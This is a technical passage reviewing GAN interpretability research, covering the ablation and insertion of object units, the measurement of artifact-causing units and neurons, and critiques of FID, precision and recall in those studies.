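Trees are a fairly easy case, because a church looks complete without them. Bau and colleagues also studied a generator of conference rooms, where they searched for a set of twenty units for each of five kinds of object. They switched off each set and measured how many of the object's pixels disappeared from 1,000 random images. This erased most of the pixels of people, curtains and windows. Tables and chairs became smaller and sparser but rarely disappeared.

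Switching off the twenty chair units shrinks the chairs in a conference room but does not remove them. The units therefore affect chairs, but the generator can still draw chairs without them. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *On the Units of GANs*, attributed this to the lack of a "simple causal encoding" for tables and chairs, and suggested that the generator has learned to always draw chairs in a conference room.

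The same kind of object can be easy to erase in one generator and hard in another. The researchers looked for twenty window units in each of five generators, trained separately on conference rooms, churches, living rooms, kitchens and bedrooms. Windows could be removed cleanly from conference rooms but were harder to remove from the other scenes. In bedrooms, they were as hard to remove as tables and chairs were in conference rooms. The term "window units" therefore describes units in one trained generator, and a result from one set of training photographs may not apply to another.

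Ablating the units made windows fewer or smaller in some scenes, and in others replaced them with similar-looking objects, such as paintings. ACE counts a window that turns into a painting as a complete removal, because the segmentation network no longer labels those pixels as window, even though a framed rectangle still hangs on the wall. The score would be the same if the ablation had left a bare wall, but that result would suggest that the units control the whole rectangle and not just what makes it look like a window. To tell the two cases apart, an experimenter has to look at the images or count what replaced the lost pixels.

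### Doors and their surroundings

Insertion tests whether turning units on is enough to produce an object. To try to add one door at a single position, Bau and colleagues took twenty door units in layer4 of the church generator and set them to their fixed door values at that position. They left the rest of the layer's activations unchanged.

Setting the twenty units to the same values often produced a door on buildings, but the doors differed. Each had a size, orientation, material and style that suited the building around it. For example, a large stone wall got a heavy door that faced the right way, and a small hut got a small door. Most of a door's appearance must therefore come from the other activations at that position and around it, so the twenty units don't hold a complete picture of a door that the later layers copy into the image.

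The same intervention produced no door in the sky or on a tree. The 2020 study tested this on a larger scale. Bau and colleagues chose the twenty units with the highest IoU for doors, forced them on at each position of the map in 10,000 random images, and counted the new door pixels. With 64 positions per image, this made 640,000 insertions. Doors were easy to add to buildings, especially on top of an existing window, and nearly impossible to add in trees or sky.

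The two studies chose the units differently and set them to different values. The 2018 study set each unit to its mean activation where doors are present, while the 2020 study used the threshold for the unit's own top 1% of activations, which is calculated without regard to doors. The pattern was the same in both studies, so it doesn't seem to depend on one particular insertion value.

The intervention may succeed at windows because a window already has a frame and a place in the wall, so it needs less change than bare stone to become a door. Elsewhere, the intervention enlarged an existing door. All of these cases add door pixels and raise the score, but only some add an object that the scene didn't have.

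Because the effect varies so much from place to place, the average depends on which places the experimenter samples. Suppose the door units have an effect of 0.5 on buildings and none elsewhere. If buildings fill 40% of the positions, the average is 0.2. In a generator whose images are 80% building, the average would be 0.4 even if the units worked the same way. An average near zero could also come from a strong effect in a few suitable places.

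Context dependence also limits what a user can do with the units. In GANpaint, a drawing program the researchers built on this method, each button stands for an object such as a door, a tree or a dome and controls twenty units. Brush strokes switch the units on to draw the object or set them to zero to erase it. In one example, a dome painted onto a church replaces the steeple. According to the project page, the program doesn't always do what the user wants, and painting a door into the sky typically has no effect.

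### Following the door signal through later layers

The later layers receive the door signal even in the sky, because the experimenter forces it into layer4. To trace its effect, Bau and colleagues inserted the twenty door units at one position at a time, for a sample of positions, and compared every later layer's activations with and without the insertion.

Typical activations differ greatly in size between channels, so a raw comparison would mostly reflect the channels with the largest activations. The researchers therefore divided each channel's change by its mean absolute activation and averaged the results within each layer. For a channel with a mean absolute activation of 10, a change of 0.5 counts as 0.05. The researchers also separated the insertions that visibly changed the image from those that did not.

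The insertion overrode only 20 of the 32,768 neurons in layer4. The average change grew through the following layers and peaked at layer12, where it was still well under a tenth of the channels' usual activation in the plot that Bau and colleagues published. By layer14, the last layer before the image, the insertion had a larger effect when placed near a building than when placed near trees or sky.

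Some of the growth probably has nothing to do with doors, because convolutions spread a change at one position over a larger area from layer to layer. The difference between places is more informative, because the same twenty values went in at layer4 each time and the size of the response depended on what surrounded them.

According to Bau and colleagues, the later layers prevent doors from appearing in unsuitable places. The measurements are consistent with this, but they don't identify which layer does the blocking. The average change was largest at layer12, but the decisive step could come earlier. To find it, an experimenter would have to override activations in the later layers too, and see which change lets a door appear in the sky. The researchers listed how the generator suppresses the signal as an open question.

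When the experimenter turns on twenty units in the sky, the other 492 units at that position still have the values that go with sky, and so do the neighbouring positions. The later layers combine all of these, and twenty door values may be too few to outweigh the rest, so the blocking need not involve a special mechanism. The neighbours seem to play a role, because the search leaves out positions where no door would appear even with every unit there set to its door value. None of the original activations remain at such a position, so whatever prevents the door must come from the positions around it.

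Any rule about where doors may go must then lie in the later layers' learned weights, which determine how those layers combine their inputs. Bau took up this idea in later work collected in the thesis, hypothesizing that each layer's weights store associations between a context and what to draw there. The aim was to change one such rule for every image at once, for example so that towers have trees on top instead of pointed roofs, while altering as little else as possible. The method changed several such rules in both Progressive GANs and StyleGANs.

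## Finding and removing the units behind visual defects

Segmentation networks can find trees and doors in an image, but they have no label for defects such as a melted wall or a green smear across someone's hair. To locate these defects and the units behind them, researchers instead tried human judgement, statistics on large sets of images, and a classifier trained on defective examples. Each method produces a list of suspect units, which the researchers then ablate to see whether the images improve.

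### Twenty units picked by eye

From a sample of 1,000 generated images, Bau and colleagues (2018) displayed the ten that most activated each unit in layer4. A person then flagged the units whose images had noticeable artifacts. Finding 20 such units among the 512 typically took ten minutes, little more than a second per unit, so the defects must have been obvious.

To test the 20 units, the researchers set them all to zero in 10,000 generated images and compared those images with 50,000 real ones. Paid online workers also gave 20,000 judgments on whether altered images looked more realistic than the originals.

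| Version of the images | FID | Answers preferring it to the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 43.16 | |
| 20 flagged units ablated | 27.14 | 72.4% |
| 20 random units ablated | 43.17 | 49.9% |

As a set, the flagged units contribute to the defects in these images. Ablating random units did not change FID, and raters preferred the original images as often as the altered ones.

However, Bau and colleagues chose the 10,000 images for high activation of the flagged units, so the images were not a fair sample of the generator's output. This choice makes sense for testing whether the units cause defects, since ablating a unit that is already near zero changes almost nothing, but it doesn't show how much the generator improves overall.

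If 5% of a generator's images share a defect and the rest match real photographs on average, the defect shifts the average features of the whole output only a twentieth as far as it shifts those of the defective images. The first term of FID squares this shift, so the term is only 1/400 as large for the whole output as for the defective images alone.

The result therefore doesn't support the paper's remark that this change "beats state-of-the-art GANs models". Published FIDs normally describe unselected images. Karras and colleagues, for example, reported an FID of 7.30 on 50,000 images for a Progressive GAN trained on faces. To support the remark, Bau and colleagues would have needed the FID of a random sample before and after the ablation.

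The random control is also weaker than it looks. In images selected for high activation of the flagged units, setting those units to zero changes the layer more than zeroing randomly chosen units, which mostly have ordinary values. A closer control would ablate 20 units that are just as active in the test images, but for which the images that activate them most look natural.

### An automatic score for each unit

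Bau and colleagues also tried to replace the human judgement with a score, the unit FID:

1. Generate 200,000 images and record how strongly each one activates the unit.
2. Keep the 10,000 images with the highest activation.
3. Compute the FID between these and 50,000 real images.
4. Repeat for every unit in the layer and rank the units from the highest FID, which is the worst, to the lowest.

Most units scored well, but a few scored much worse. Of the 20 worst, ten were also among the 20 that people had flagged. This agreement is partial but far better than chance, since two random sets of 20 units out of 512 would share fewer than one on average.

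| Units ablated | Number | FID |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 43.16 |
| Flagged by eye | 20 | 27.14 |
| Highest unit FID | 20 | 27.6 |
| On either list | 30 | 26.1 |
| Random | 20 | 43.17 |

The two lists work almost equally well, although half their units differ. Perhaps the ten shared units cause most of the defects and the other ten on each list hardly matter. Or the defects may depend on a larger group of units, and each list contains enough of them to suppress most of the defects. Ablating only the ten shared units would help decide between these explanations. If FID fell to about 27, the other ten on each list would be unnecessary.

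### Natural images with a bad score

Unit FID can also pick out units unrelated to defects. *Automatic Correction of Internal Units in Generative Neural Networks* (Tousi, Jeong and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of unit 134 in layer 6 of a Progressive GAN trained on church images. It has the fifth-worst FID of the layer's 512 units, yet the images that activate it most look natural.

This can happen because FID compares whole collections of images. With one feature, the formula reduces to the squared difference between the two means plus the squared difference between the two standard deviations. Suppose the feature has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in real photographs. A unit that is active for one unusual but perfectly drawn kind of church might select images with a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, which gives an FID of 2.25 + 0.25 = 2.5. Another unit might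 select a varied set of slightly damaged churches with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, which gives an FID of 1. The well-drawn churches score worse because they are farther from the average real church and less varied.

Bau and colleagues acknowledged that the images selected for each unit are a skewed sample. They relied on the worst FID scores standing out from the rest, which works only if defects raise the score more than unusual content does.

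Tousi and colleagues tested whether the discriminator, which had learned to tell generated images from real ones, could also identify defects. They used generated faces that they had labelled as normal or defective. The discriminator's outputs for the two groups overlapped too much to separate them, and worse defects did not reliably get worse scores. For example, two faces with similar faults in the background got different scores. This is probably because any statistical trace of the generator helps the discriminator during training, whether or not a person would notice it.

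### From labelled images to a map of the defect

Tousi and colleagues therefore returned to human labels, but for whole images instead of units. Their criteria for faces included defective eyes, hair that merges into the background, missing necks and patterned backgrounds. A church was defective if it was transparent or had an impossible structure, and a bedroom if its walls did not join or it had no bed. By these criteria, 38.7% of the faces, 16.8% of the churches and 40.9% of the bedrooms from three Progressive GANs were artifacts. The label thus covers many kinds of fault, from smears to missing furniture, and there is no reason to expect the same units to cause all of them.

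The researchers trained a classifier on 2,000 labelled images and some real photographs to sort images into artifact, normal and real. They kept the weights of an existing image classifier, ResNet-18, fixed and trained only a single linear layer on the features it extracted.

The labels say nothing about where in an image the defect is. To estimate that, Tousi and colleagues used a technique from Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, which highlights the parts of an image that raise a classifier's score for a chosen class. Let A^k be the k-th map in the classifier's last convolutional layer, y the score for "artifact", and Z the number of positions in a map. Then

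$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}} \qquad\qquad M = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

The weight α_k measures how much the artifact score would rise, on average over positions, if the activations in map k increased slightly. The second formula adds up the weighted maps and replaces negative totals with zero. For example, if two maps have weights 2 and −1, a position where their activations are 3 and 1 gets a value of 5. A position where they are 1 and 4 has a total of −2 and gets 0. Enlarging M to the size of the image gives a mask of the defective region.

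Tousi and colleagues' classifier averages each map over all positions and feeds the result straight into the linear layer. The α for each map is therefore the weight the layer learned for it, up to a constant factor.

Such a mask marks whatever the classifier uses to detect a defect, which may be the defect itself or something that often appeared alongside defects in the labelled images. The method is imprecise even for ordinary objects. When Selvaraju and colleagues used it with VGG-16 to draw boxes around objects in photographs, the result was wrong for 56.5% of the images, including the 30.4% that VGG-16 had misclassified.

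### The defective score

Each unit's defective score is the average IoU between the unit's active region and the mask:

$$DS_{l,u} = \frac{1}{|X_a|}\sum_{x \in X_a}\frac{|A_u(x) \cap L(x)|}{|A_u(x) \cup L(x)|}$$

Here X_a is the set of artifact images, L(x) is the mask for image x, and A_u(x) is the region where unit u in layer l exceeds its threshold. Tousi and colleagues set each unit's threshold so that 0.5% of its activations over all images exceed it. The procedure is similar to dissection, but it uses the classifier's mask instead of a segmentation of trees or doors.

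Activity in normal images does not enlarge the denominator the way activity outside trees does in dissection, because the average includes only artifact images. Such activity lowers the score only indirectly, by using up part of the unit's 0.5%.

Averaging over all kinds of artifacts also favours the common ones. A unit that fits a rare defect exactly, with an IoU of 1 in 2% of the artifact images and 0 in the rest, scores 0.02. A unit that fits loosely, with an IoU of 0.1 in half of the images, scores 0.05 and ranks higher. This order is wrong for a researcher who wants to remove the rare defect.

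### Why a longer list is not always better

Tousi and colleagues first ablated the top 20 units in layer 6 of the church generator, ranking them once by unit FID and once by defective score. Both ablations left normal images almost unchanged. The ablation based on defective score worked better on an unnatural shadow, but neither repaired a hole in a church wall or a texture defect.

To see why, the researchers examined what each unit in the layer represented. They generated 20,000 images and, for each unit, took the 20 that activated it most. They then averaged the layer's activations over those 20 images and ran the rest of the generator on the average. This gave a recognizable picture for some units, but a blur for others, such as unit 278, because their top images had little in common. When the researchers grouped the pictures by type of defect, they found that several units shared each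 type.

Neither automatic list of 20 units included all the units associated with the texture defect. When the researchers picked 15 such units by hand and ablated them, the defect went away. This is direct evidence that ablating a group of units can remove a defect even when ablating only part of the group does not, although the researchers did not report which of the 15 were needed.

Ablating more units can shrink a defect further, but it also removes things that belong in the picture. In one church image, ablating more units shrank a stain in the top right corner but made the trees and the church worse. Tousi and colleagues found that FID rose steeply as they ablated more of layer 6, for churches, bedrooms and faces. A unit far down the list may overlap somewhat with defects, but it probably has more to do with ordinary content.

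### Turning units down through several layers

Their solution, sequential correction, reduces activations instead of setting them to zero and spreads the changes over several layers. It needs the defective scores in advance, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1 in each layer. For a new latent vector, it then works as follows:

1. Run the generator's next layer on the current activations.
2. Find the units with the highest defective scores in that layer. The standard setting is the top 20%.
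3. Multiply the whole map of each selected unit by λ(1 − DS), with λ = 0.9.
4. Pass the altered activations to the next layer and repeat, up to a chosen stopping layer.
5. Run the remaining layers normally to produce the image.

A selected unit with a rescaled score of 1 is switched off entirely. A unit with a score of 0.5 keeps 45% of its activation, and one with a score of 0.2 keeps 72%. With λ = 0, the method would be ordinary ablation in every layer up to the stopping layer.

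The changes compound from layer to layer. A Progressive GAN normalizes the units at each position, which would largely undo a uniform reduction of all of them. Reducing only some units still changes the balance between them, which affects the later layers.

Tousi and colleagues chose the settings by testing them on faces. Selecting 20% of the units per layer gave the best FID. Stopping at any of the early layers gave similar FID, but FID rose sharply when the corrections continued to layer 9 or 12. They also compared realism scores for stopping at layers 1, 3, 6, 9 and 12, and layer 6 did best. With 512 units in each of the six layers, the procedure turns down about 600 units, a much broader intervention than ablating 20.

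### Large gains on churches, small ones on faces

The main comparison used 1,000 artifact images from each of the three generators. Unit FID and the defective score selected units in layer 6 only, while sequential correction changed layers 1 to 6. For reference, Tousi and colleagues also scored 1,000 images that people had labelled normal.

| Images | Churches | Faces | Bedrooms |
|---|---|---|---|
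| Artifacts, uncorrected | 46.95 | 36.16 | 61.17 |
| Random units ablated | 53.43 | 42.10 | 67.46 |
| Highest unit FID ablated | 40.66 | 44.37 | 48.48 |
| Highest defective score ablated | 32.82 | 35.40 | 44.93 |
| Sequential correction | 23.96 | 34.71 | 40.71 |
| Normal images | 22.37 | 29.80 | 29.15 |

On churches and bedrooms, ablating units by either ranking improved the images, and the defective score worked better than unit FID. On faces, ablating the units with the worst unit FID raised the FID of the images from 36.16 to 44.37, which was worse than ablating random units. A ranking that identifies harmful units in one generator can evidently pick out useful ones in another. On faces, units that draw hats or unusual backgrounds could get a bad unit FID, as well as a poor average realism score.

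Sequential correction had the lowest FID in all three cases, but the comparison doesn't show which part of the method is responsible. Sequential correction changes more layers than the single-layer version and also turns units down gradually. A matched random control would turn down a randomly chosen 20% of the units in each of six layers, using the same range of factors.

Some evidence suggests that turning units down does not by itself improve images. *An Unsupervised Way to Understand Artifact Generating Internal Units* (Jeong, Han and Choi, 2021) applied the same graded ablation to units chosen without labels. The average realism score rose for Progressive GAN faces but fell for churches and bedrooms.

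These FIDs also come from small samples. Chong and Forsyth (2019) showed in *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them* that FID has a bias roughly proportional to 1/N, where N is the number of generated images, and that the size of the bias depends on the generator. In one experiment, two networks with the same architecture swapped ranks as N changed. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) proved in *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance* that for Gaussian features the bias can be as large as order d²/n, where d is the number of features and n the number of images.

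FID normally uses 2,048 features, so 1,000 images are too few even for a covariance matrix of full rank. The normal faces in the table scored 29.80, although people had judged them free of defects. The unselected faces from Karras and colleagues scored 7.30 with 50,000 images, and much of the gap probably comes from sample size. The table's scores are therefore best compared with its bottom row, not with FIDs from other studies, including the 27.14 that Bau and colleagues obtained from 10,000 images.

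Using equal sample sizes doesn't completely solve the problem, because changing a generator can also change the bias in its FID. The bias is smaller when the features vary less, so a correction that makes images simpler and more alike can lower the measured FID partly by reducing the bias. This is unlikely to explain the 23-point drop on churches, but it could matter for the 1.45-point drop on faces.

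### What people saw in the corrected images

For each generator, raters relabelled 500 corrected artifact images using the original criteria and judged whether each had improved. The last column below, calculated from the previous table, gives the share of the FID gap between artifact and normal images that sequential correction closed.

| Generator | Relabelled as normal | Judged improved | FID gap closed |
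|---|---|---|---|
| Churches | 54.5% | 86.1% | 94% |
| Faces | 53.0% | 96.0% | 23% |
| Bedrooms | 46.8% | 95.5% | 64% |

Measured by FID, the churches became nearly as good as normal images, while the faces barely changed. But the raters relabelled about half of the images as normal in each case, and they judged a smaller share of churches than of faces to have improved. The human results suggest that the method often removes visible faults from faces without bringing the whole collection much closer to real photographs. Someone who had only the FIDs would conclude that it mostly fails on faces.

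About half of the corrected images still counted as artifacts, so "improved" often means only that the defect was smaller. The relabelling figures also lack a baseline. Some images are borderline, and raters might have relabelled some of these as normal even without a correction. Including unaltered artifact images in the same task would have shown how many.

### Newer generators and lost glasses

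Tousi and colleagues had to change the method for StyleGAN2. Its effective convolution weights differ from image to image, which makes a fixed list of defective units harder to define, so they scored the units separately for each image, using that image's mask. They reused the classifier they had trained on Progressive GAN faces. They followed the same procedure for U-net GAN, a variant of the large GAN BigGAN.

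| Generator of faces | FID before | FID after |
|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 | 117.91 | 113.08 |
| U-net GAN | 145.15 | 143.85 |

These are reductions of 4% and 1%, measured on 100 artifact images per generator. The scores are very high mostly because the samples are so small, which also makes the change for U-net GAN in particular weak evidence of improvement. For StyleGAN2, both FID and the realism score improved as the corrections extended further into the network, up to the middle layers.

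Sequential correction also removed things that were not defects. In several portraits with a faulty background, the person's glasses or sunglasses disappeared along with the fault. Tousi and colleagues suspect that the classifier had learned undesirable features. If glasses were more common in the images labelled as artifacts, the masks would tend to cover the glasses, and the units that draw them would get high defective scores and be ablated.

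Other corrections altered the whole picture. One repaired an unclear pattern on a church door but changed the structure of the building, and another removed stains from a portrait but changed the angle of the face. Tousi and colleagues attribute such side effects to averaging the scores over many images, which applies the same correction to every picture, whether or not it has the defect.

To limit them, the researchers tried a local version that replaces the factor λ(1 − DS) with 1 − L(x), where L(x) is the image's own mask, shrunk to the size of the layer. Activations outside the mask then keep their full value at that step. This protected the unmasked parts of faces, but it can't preserve glasses that the mask covers.

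A map of defects can help repair a model through further training, without identifying which part of the network causes them. Lee, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Refining Visual Artifacts in Diffusion Models via Explainable AI-based Flaw Activation Maps*, trained a classifier to tell real images from generated ones and used Grad-CAM to mark the regions it relied on to identify the generated ones. In the second half of a diffusion model's training, they added stronger noise to those regions and gave them more weight in the network's attention layers. FID fell from 8.99 to 8.37 on faces and from 27.0 to 19.7 on flowers.

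### From a set of units to a single unit

Unit FID and the defective score both measure co-occurrence, so the causal evidence comes only from ablating the units afterwards. The main experiments ablated either 20 units or several hundred at once.

The term "artifact units" can therefore cover very different situations. All 20 units that Bau and colleagues flagged may contribute a little to the defects, or five of them may produce nearly all the damage while the other 15 are merely active in the same images. Ablating all 20 would give an FID of 27.14 in either case.

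Checking each unit in a set of 20 takes little compute. An experimenter could ablate each unit alone, then ablate all 20 and restore one at a time, keeping the other 19 ablated. This takes 41 altered images per latent vector, including one with the whole set removed. If the defect returns when one unit is restored, that unit can produce it without the other 19. Restoration would identify interchangeable units, and the single ablations would identify units that produce a defect only in combination.

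A unit that passes both tests may still not be where the defect begins. A unit in layer 4 may only carry forward a fault that arose in layer 2, and silencing the layer 4 unit would still clean up the image. Choi, Chang and Choi (2022) object in *Can We Find Neurons that Cause Unrealistic Images in Deep Generative Networks?* that neither Bau and colleagues nor Tousi and colleagues analysed the root cause of artifacts, and that their methods need manual sorting or extra training.

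## Ranking neurons by how often and how locally they activate

Choi and colleagues wanted to avoid manual sorting and extra training, so they looked for the source of defects using only the generator's activations. They measured how often each neuron is active. Jeong and colleagues measured how far the latent vector can move before a neuron becomes inactive. Both methods score single neurons, so two positions in the same unit's map can get different scores.

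### How often a neuron is active

Choi and colleagues call a neuron active in an image if its activation is above zero. The neuron's activation rate is the share of latent vectors for which it is active:

$$R_n = \mathbb{E}_z\big[\mathbf{1}(a_n(z) > 0)\big]$$

Here a_n(z) is the activation of neuron n for latent vector z, and the bold 1 equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The researchers estimated the rates from 30,000 random latent vectors, so a neuron that was active for 6,000 of them has a rate of 0.2. The rate doesn't depend on the size of the activation, so a neuron that outputs 0.01 in every image has a rate of 1, while one that outputs 50 in only a tenth of the images has a rate of 0.1.

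Their hypothesis is that frequently active neurons build what most images have in common and rarely active ones add variety. Defects would then arise when the unusual content comes out wrong. To test this, they used a procedure called sequential ablation:

1. Choose which layers to alter and a maximum activation rate, normally 0.3.
2. Run the generator's next layer on the current activations.
3. If that layer is one of the chosen ones, find the neurons that are active in this image and whose rate is no higher than the maximum. Set them to zero.
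4. Pass the result to the next layer and repeat until the image is complete.

Sequential ablation can turn off a unit at the chin while leaving it active in the background, which the standard graded ablation of Tousi and colleagues cannot do.

Because each neuron has a fixed position, its rate also depends on how the training photographs are framed. In aligned portraits the eyes are always in about the same place, but in photographs of cats they can be almost anywhere. Suppose a unit draws cats' eyes, and any given position contains an eye in 10% of images. Each of the unit's neurons then has a rate of about 0.1, as low as that of a neuron behind a rare defect, even though the unit is needed for nearly every cat. Choi and colleagues accept that their method may work better on well-aligned images.

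### Images with many rarely active neurons

For each generator, the researchers made 50,000 images and, in each one, counted the active neurons with activation rates up to 0.3 in three early layers, with maps of 4 by 4, 8 by 8 and 16 by 16. The 16 by 16 layer has 76% of the neurons in these layers, so it probably contributes most of the count. The researchers then compared the 2,000 images with the fewest such neurons and the 2,000 with the most, using 10,000 real images as the reference.

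| Generator | Precision, fewest | Precision, most | Recall, fewest | Recall, most | Realism, fewest | Realism, most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive GAN, faces | 0.92 | 0.46 | 0.11 | 0.32 | 1.09 | 0.99 |
| Progressive GAN, cats | 0.85 | 0.47 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 1.07 | 1.00 |
| Progressive GAN, churches | 0.90 | 0.42 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 1.08 | 0.99 |
| StyleGAN2, faces | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 1.11 | 1.04 |
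| StyleGAN2, cats | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.14 | 0.40 | 1.09 | 1.02 |
| StyleGAN2, churches | 0.83 | 0.49 | 0.22 | 0.36 | 1.06 | 1.00 |

In all six generators, the images with many rarely active neurons had lower precision and realism but higher recall, so the count is related to image quality. However, each group is only 4% of the sample, and the table has no randomly chosen group for comparison. The count is also a poor guide to the quality of a single image. For StyleGAN2 faces, the average realism scores of the two groups differ by 0.07, about as much as scores typically vary within each group.

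Choi and colleagues interpret the table as a trade-off between fidelity and diversity, in which the generator produces more defects where it produces more variety. The precision figures support the claim about defects, but the claim about variety depends on recall, which can rise for a reason unrelated to real variety.

*Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models* (Naeem, Oh and colleagues, 2020) explains how unrealistic images can inflate recall, the fraction of real images that fall inside a sphere around at least one generated image. Unrealistic images that lie far apart get very large spheres. For example, if ten real images sit at positions 1 to 10 on a line, two generated images sit at −5 and 16, and each sphere reaches the nearest other generated image, then both spheres have radius 21 and contain all ten real images. Recall is therefore 1, the maximum, although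 neither generated image resembles a real one.

Naeem and colleagues proposed coverage, a measure that draws the spheres around the real images and counts how many contain a generated one. In the example, coverage is 0. But one generated image at 5.5 would lie inside the spheres of the real images at 5 and 6, so coverage would count it twice. *CADMA* (2026) prevents this by matching each generated image to at most one real image. In tests where the right answer was known, the average error was 0.21 for both recall and coverage, and 0.03 for the matching score.

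The recall gaps in the table above range from 0.02 to 0.26, so an error of that size could account for most of them. The tests in *CADMA* were deliberately severe, though, so the error here may be smaller. In *Position*, Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025) ran simple checks on twelve measures of realism and variety, and every measure failed many of the checks. They advise against using precision or recall in the form used here when outliers matter, as they do in a group selected for being unusual.

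### Unusual images are not always defective

Some unusual images have no defects. Han, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Rarity Score*, defined the rarity of a generated image as the radius of the smallest sphere, centred on a real image, that contains it. A large radius means that even the real images nearby are far apart. An image outside every sphere gets no score, because it may be defective. The StyleGAN2 faces with the highest rarity scores had features such as fancy hats and colourful makeup.

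This score would help separate well-formed but unusual pictures from defective ones among the images with many rarely active neurons. In that group, 46% of the Progressive GAN faces fell inside the region of real images, so rarely active neurons may often draw unusual things correctly.

Rare neurons and defects could also have a common cause. A generator gets little practice at kinds of image that are scarce in its training data, so it may draw them badly, and neurons specific to such images would seldom be active. Xu, Le and Samaras (2024), in *Assessing Sample Quality via the Latent Space of Generative Models*, found that images from sparsely populated parts of the latent space were often distorted. They scored each latent vector by its closeness to a large set of others:

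$$D(z) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{-\|z - z_i\|^2 / 2\sigma^2}$$

A vector with many close neighbours gets a high score, and σ sets how quickly a neighbour's influence fades with distance. For StyleGAN2, the researchers measured distances between the mapping network's outputs. The lowest-scoring faces and animals were often badly distorted. The lowest-scoring medical images were mostly blank but not visibly degraded, probably because a blank picture is easy to draw.

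If scarce training data causes both poor images and the activation of rare neurons, counting those neurons would identify poor images even if the neurons did no harm. Researchers can test whether they do harm by ablating them.

### Removing the rare neurons

Choi and colleagues labelled 10,000 StyleGAN2 faces by hand and found 1,300 artifacts. They altered these images in several ways and computed the FID against 10,000 real photographs. The FID was 48.9 without ablation. In the random control, they set 30% of the active neurons to zero.

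| Active neurons set to zero | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layers 0, 1 | Layers 0, 1, 3 | Layers 0, 1, 3, 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate up to 0.1 | 48.7 | 46.9 | 41.5 | 46.8 | 40.3 | 38.3 |
| Rate up to 0.3 | 44.9 | 37.0 | 31.9 | 35.6 | 29.6 | 39.2 |
| Rate up to 0.5 | 36.3 | 31.6 | 33.4 | 30.9 | 38.5 | 56.7 |
| Rate up to 0.7 | 240.8 | 241.2 | 259.0 | 233.3 | 277.7 | 342.5 |
| Rate above 0.7 | 74.1 | 124.1 | 118.6 | 147.2 | 155.1 | 163.0 |
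| Random 30% | 43.5 | 44.5 | 55.4 | 52.4 | 178.0 | 226.7 |

The best result, 29.6, came from removing neurons with rates up to 0.3 in layers 0, 1 and 3. Other settings came close, such as removing neurons with rates up to 0.5 in layer 1 alone, which gave 31.6, so neither the exact threshold nor the use of three layers is essential. The researchers compared the settings on the same 1,300 images they used to report the best score, so that score is probably slightly too good.

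Small samples also affect these figures. *Demystifying MMD GANs* (2018) reports an FID of about 8.1 between two sets of real photographs from the same collection with 10,000 images, and the value was still falling towards zero as the sample grew. An ablation can change the size of this sampling bias, but that is unlikely to explain the whole 19-point improvement.

It is less clear what the ablation removed, because the label "artifact" covered both distorted faces and strange objects resembling hats, hands or microphones. Sequential ablation removed distorted hands from portraits, and also watermarks from pictures of cats and churches. The generator had presumably learned the watermarks from real photographs, so removing them makes a picture cleaner but doesn't show that the neurons had malfunctioned.

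With a maximum rate of 0.5, the images lost much of their individual character. The effect resembles truncation, a common technique that improves quality but reduces variety by moving the latent vector towards the average one. Choi and colleagues did not report the recall of the repaired images, which would help show how much variety was lost through ablation.

In one StyleGAN2 portrait, a strange object appeared on the chin, where many rare neurons were active in layers 5 and 7. Ablating rare neurons in layers 0, 1 and 3 removed both the object and the rare activity at the chin in the later layers. In this image, at least, the activity in layers 5 and 7 depended on the earlier layers. When the researchers extended the ablation to layers 5 and 7, most of the background vanished and the hairstyle changed.

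### Do frequent neurons carry the essential structure?

Removing the neurons with rates above 0.7 from layers 0, 1 and 3 raised the FID to 155.1, which Choi and colleagues take as evidence that frequent neurons generate the essential parts of an image. But removing a random 30% of active neurons from the same layers did more harm, raising the FID to 178.0. Removing all the neurons with rates up to 0.7 raised it to 277.7, so the less frequent neurons are indispensable as a group.

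Much of that damage comes from neurons in the middle of the range. Increasing the maximum rate from 0.5 to 0.7 raised the FID from 38.5 to 277.7, so the generator depends heavily on neurons that are active in 50–70% of images. A neuron whose activations are spread evenly around zero has a rate of about 0.5, and there may simply be many neurons near that value.

None of these comparisons keeps the number of removed neurons constant. Suppose a layer has 10,000 neurons with a rate of 0.1, 10,000 with a rate of 0.6 and 10,000 with a rate of 0.9. On average, 1,000 + 6,000 + 9,000 = 16,000 neurons are then active per image.

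| Rule | Active neurons removed | Share of all active neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Rate up to 0.3 | 1,000 | 6% |
| Rate up to 0.7 | 7,000 | 44% |
| Rate above 0.7 | 9,000 | 56% |
| Random 30% | 4,800 | 30% |

In this example, removing the rare neurons is by far the mildest intervention, and it would probably do the least damage even if rate were unrelated to a neuron's role. The paper doesn't give the real counts. A fairer control would remove the same number of active neurons from each image and layer as the rare-neuron rule does, but choose them at random.

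In layer 0, removing random neurons lowered the FID from 48.9 to 43.5, slightly better than the 44.9 from removing neurons with rates up to 0.3, so there is no sign that choosing rare neurons helps in that layer. In layer 3, the FID was 31.9 after removing rare neurons and 55.4 after removing random ones. The layer 3 result is better evidence for the hypothesis, although the random control may have removed many more neurons there.

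Setting activations to zero also affects rarely and frequently active neurons differently. A neuron with a rate of 0.1 is at or below zero in 90% of images, so ablation brings it close to its usual state. Zero is an unusual value for a neuron with a rate of 0.9, which could explain some of the damage from removing frequent neurons.

The altered pictures are in some ways more informative than the FIDs. When the researchers removed the frequent neurons, faces and cats lost their basic shapes, but oddities such as a blue smear on a cat picture remained. Removing the rare neurons got rid of the oddities and kept the basic shapes. The number of neurons removed can't easily explain these opposite effects, so the two groups probably have different roles in these images, though the researchers show only a few examples.

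### Neurons that are active near only one latent vector

Jeong and colleagues started with two units in layer 6 of a Progressive GAN trained on faces. One matched a defective red background and the other a well-drawn mouth. They changed the latent vector step by step and recorded one neuron from each unit. The mouth neuron stayed highly active over a large area of the latent space, while the background neuron was highly active only in a small area, a pattern they call local activation.

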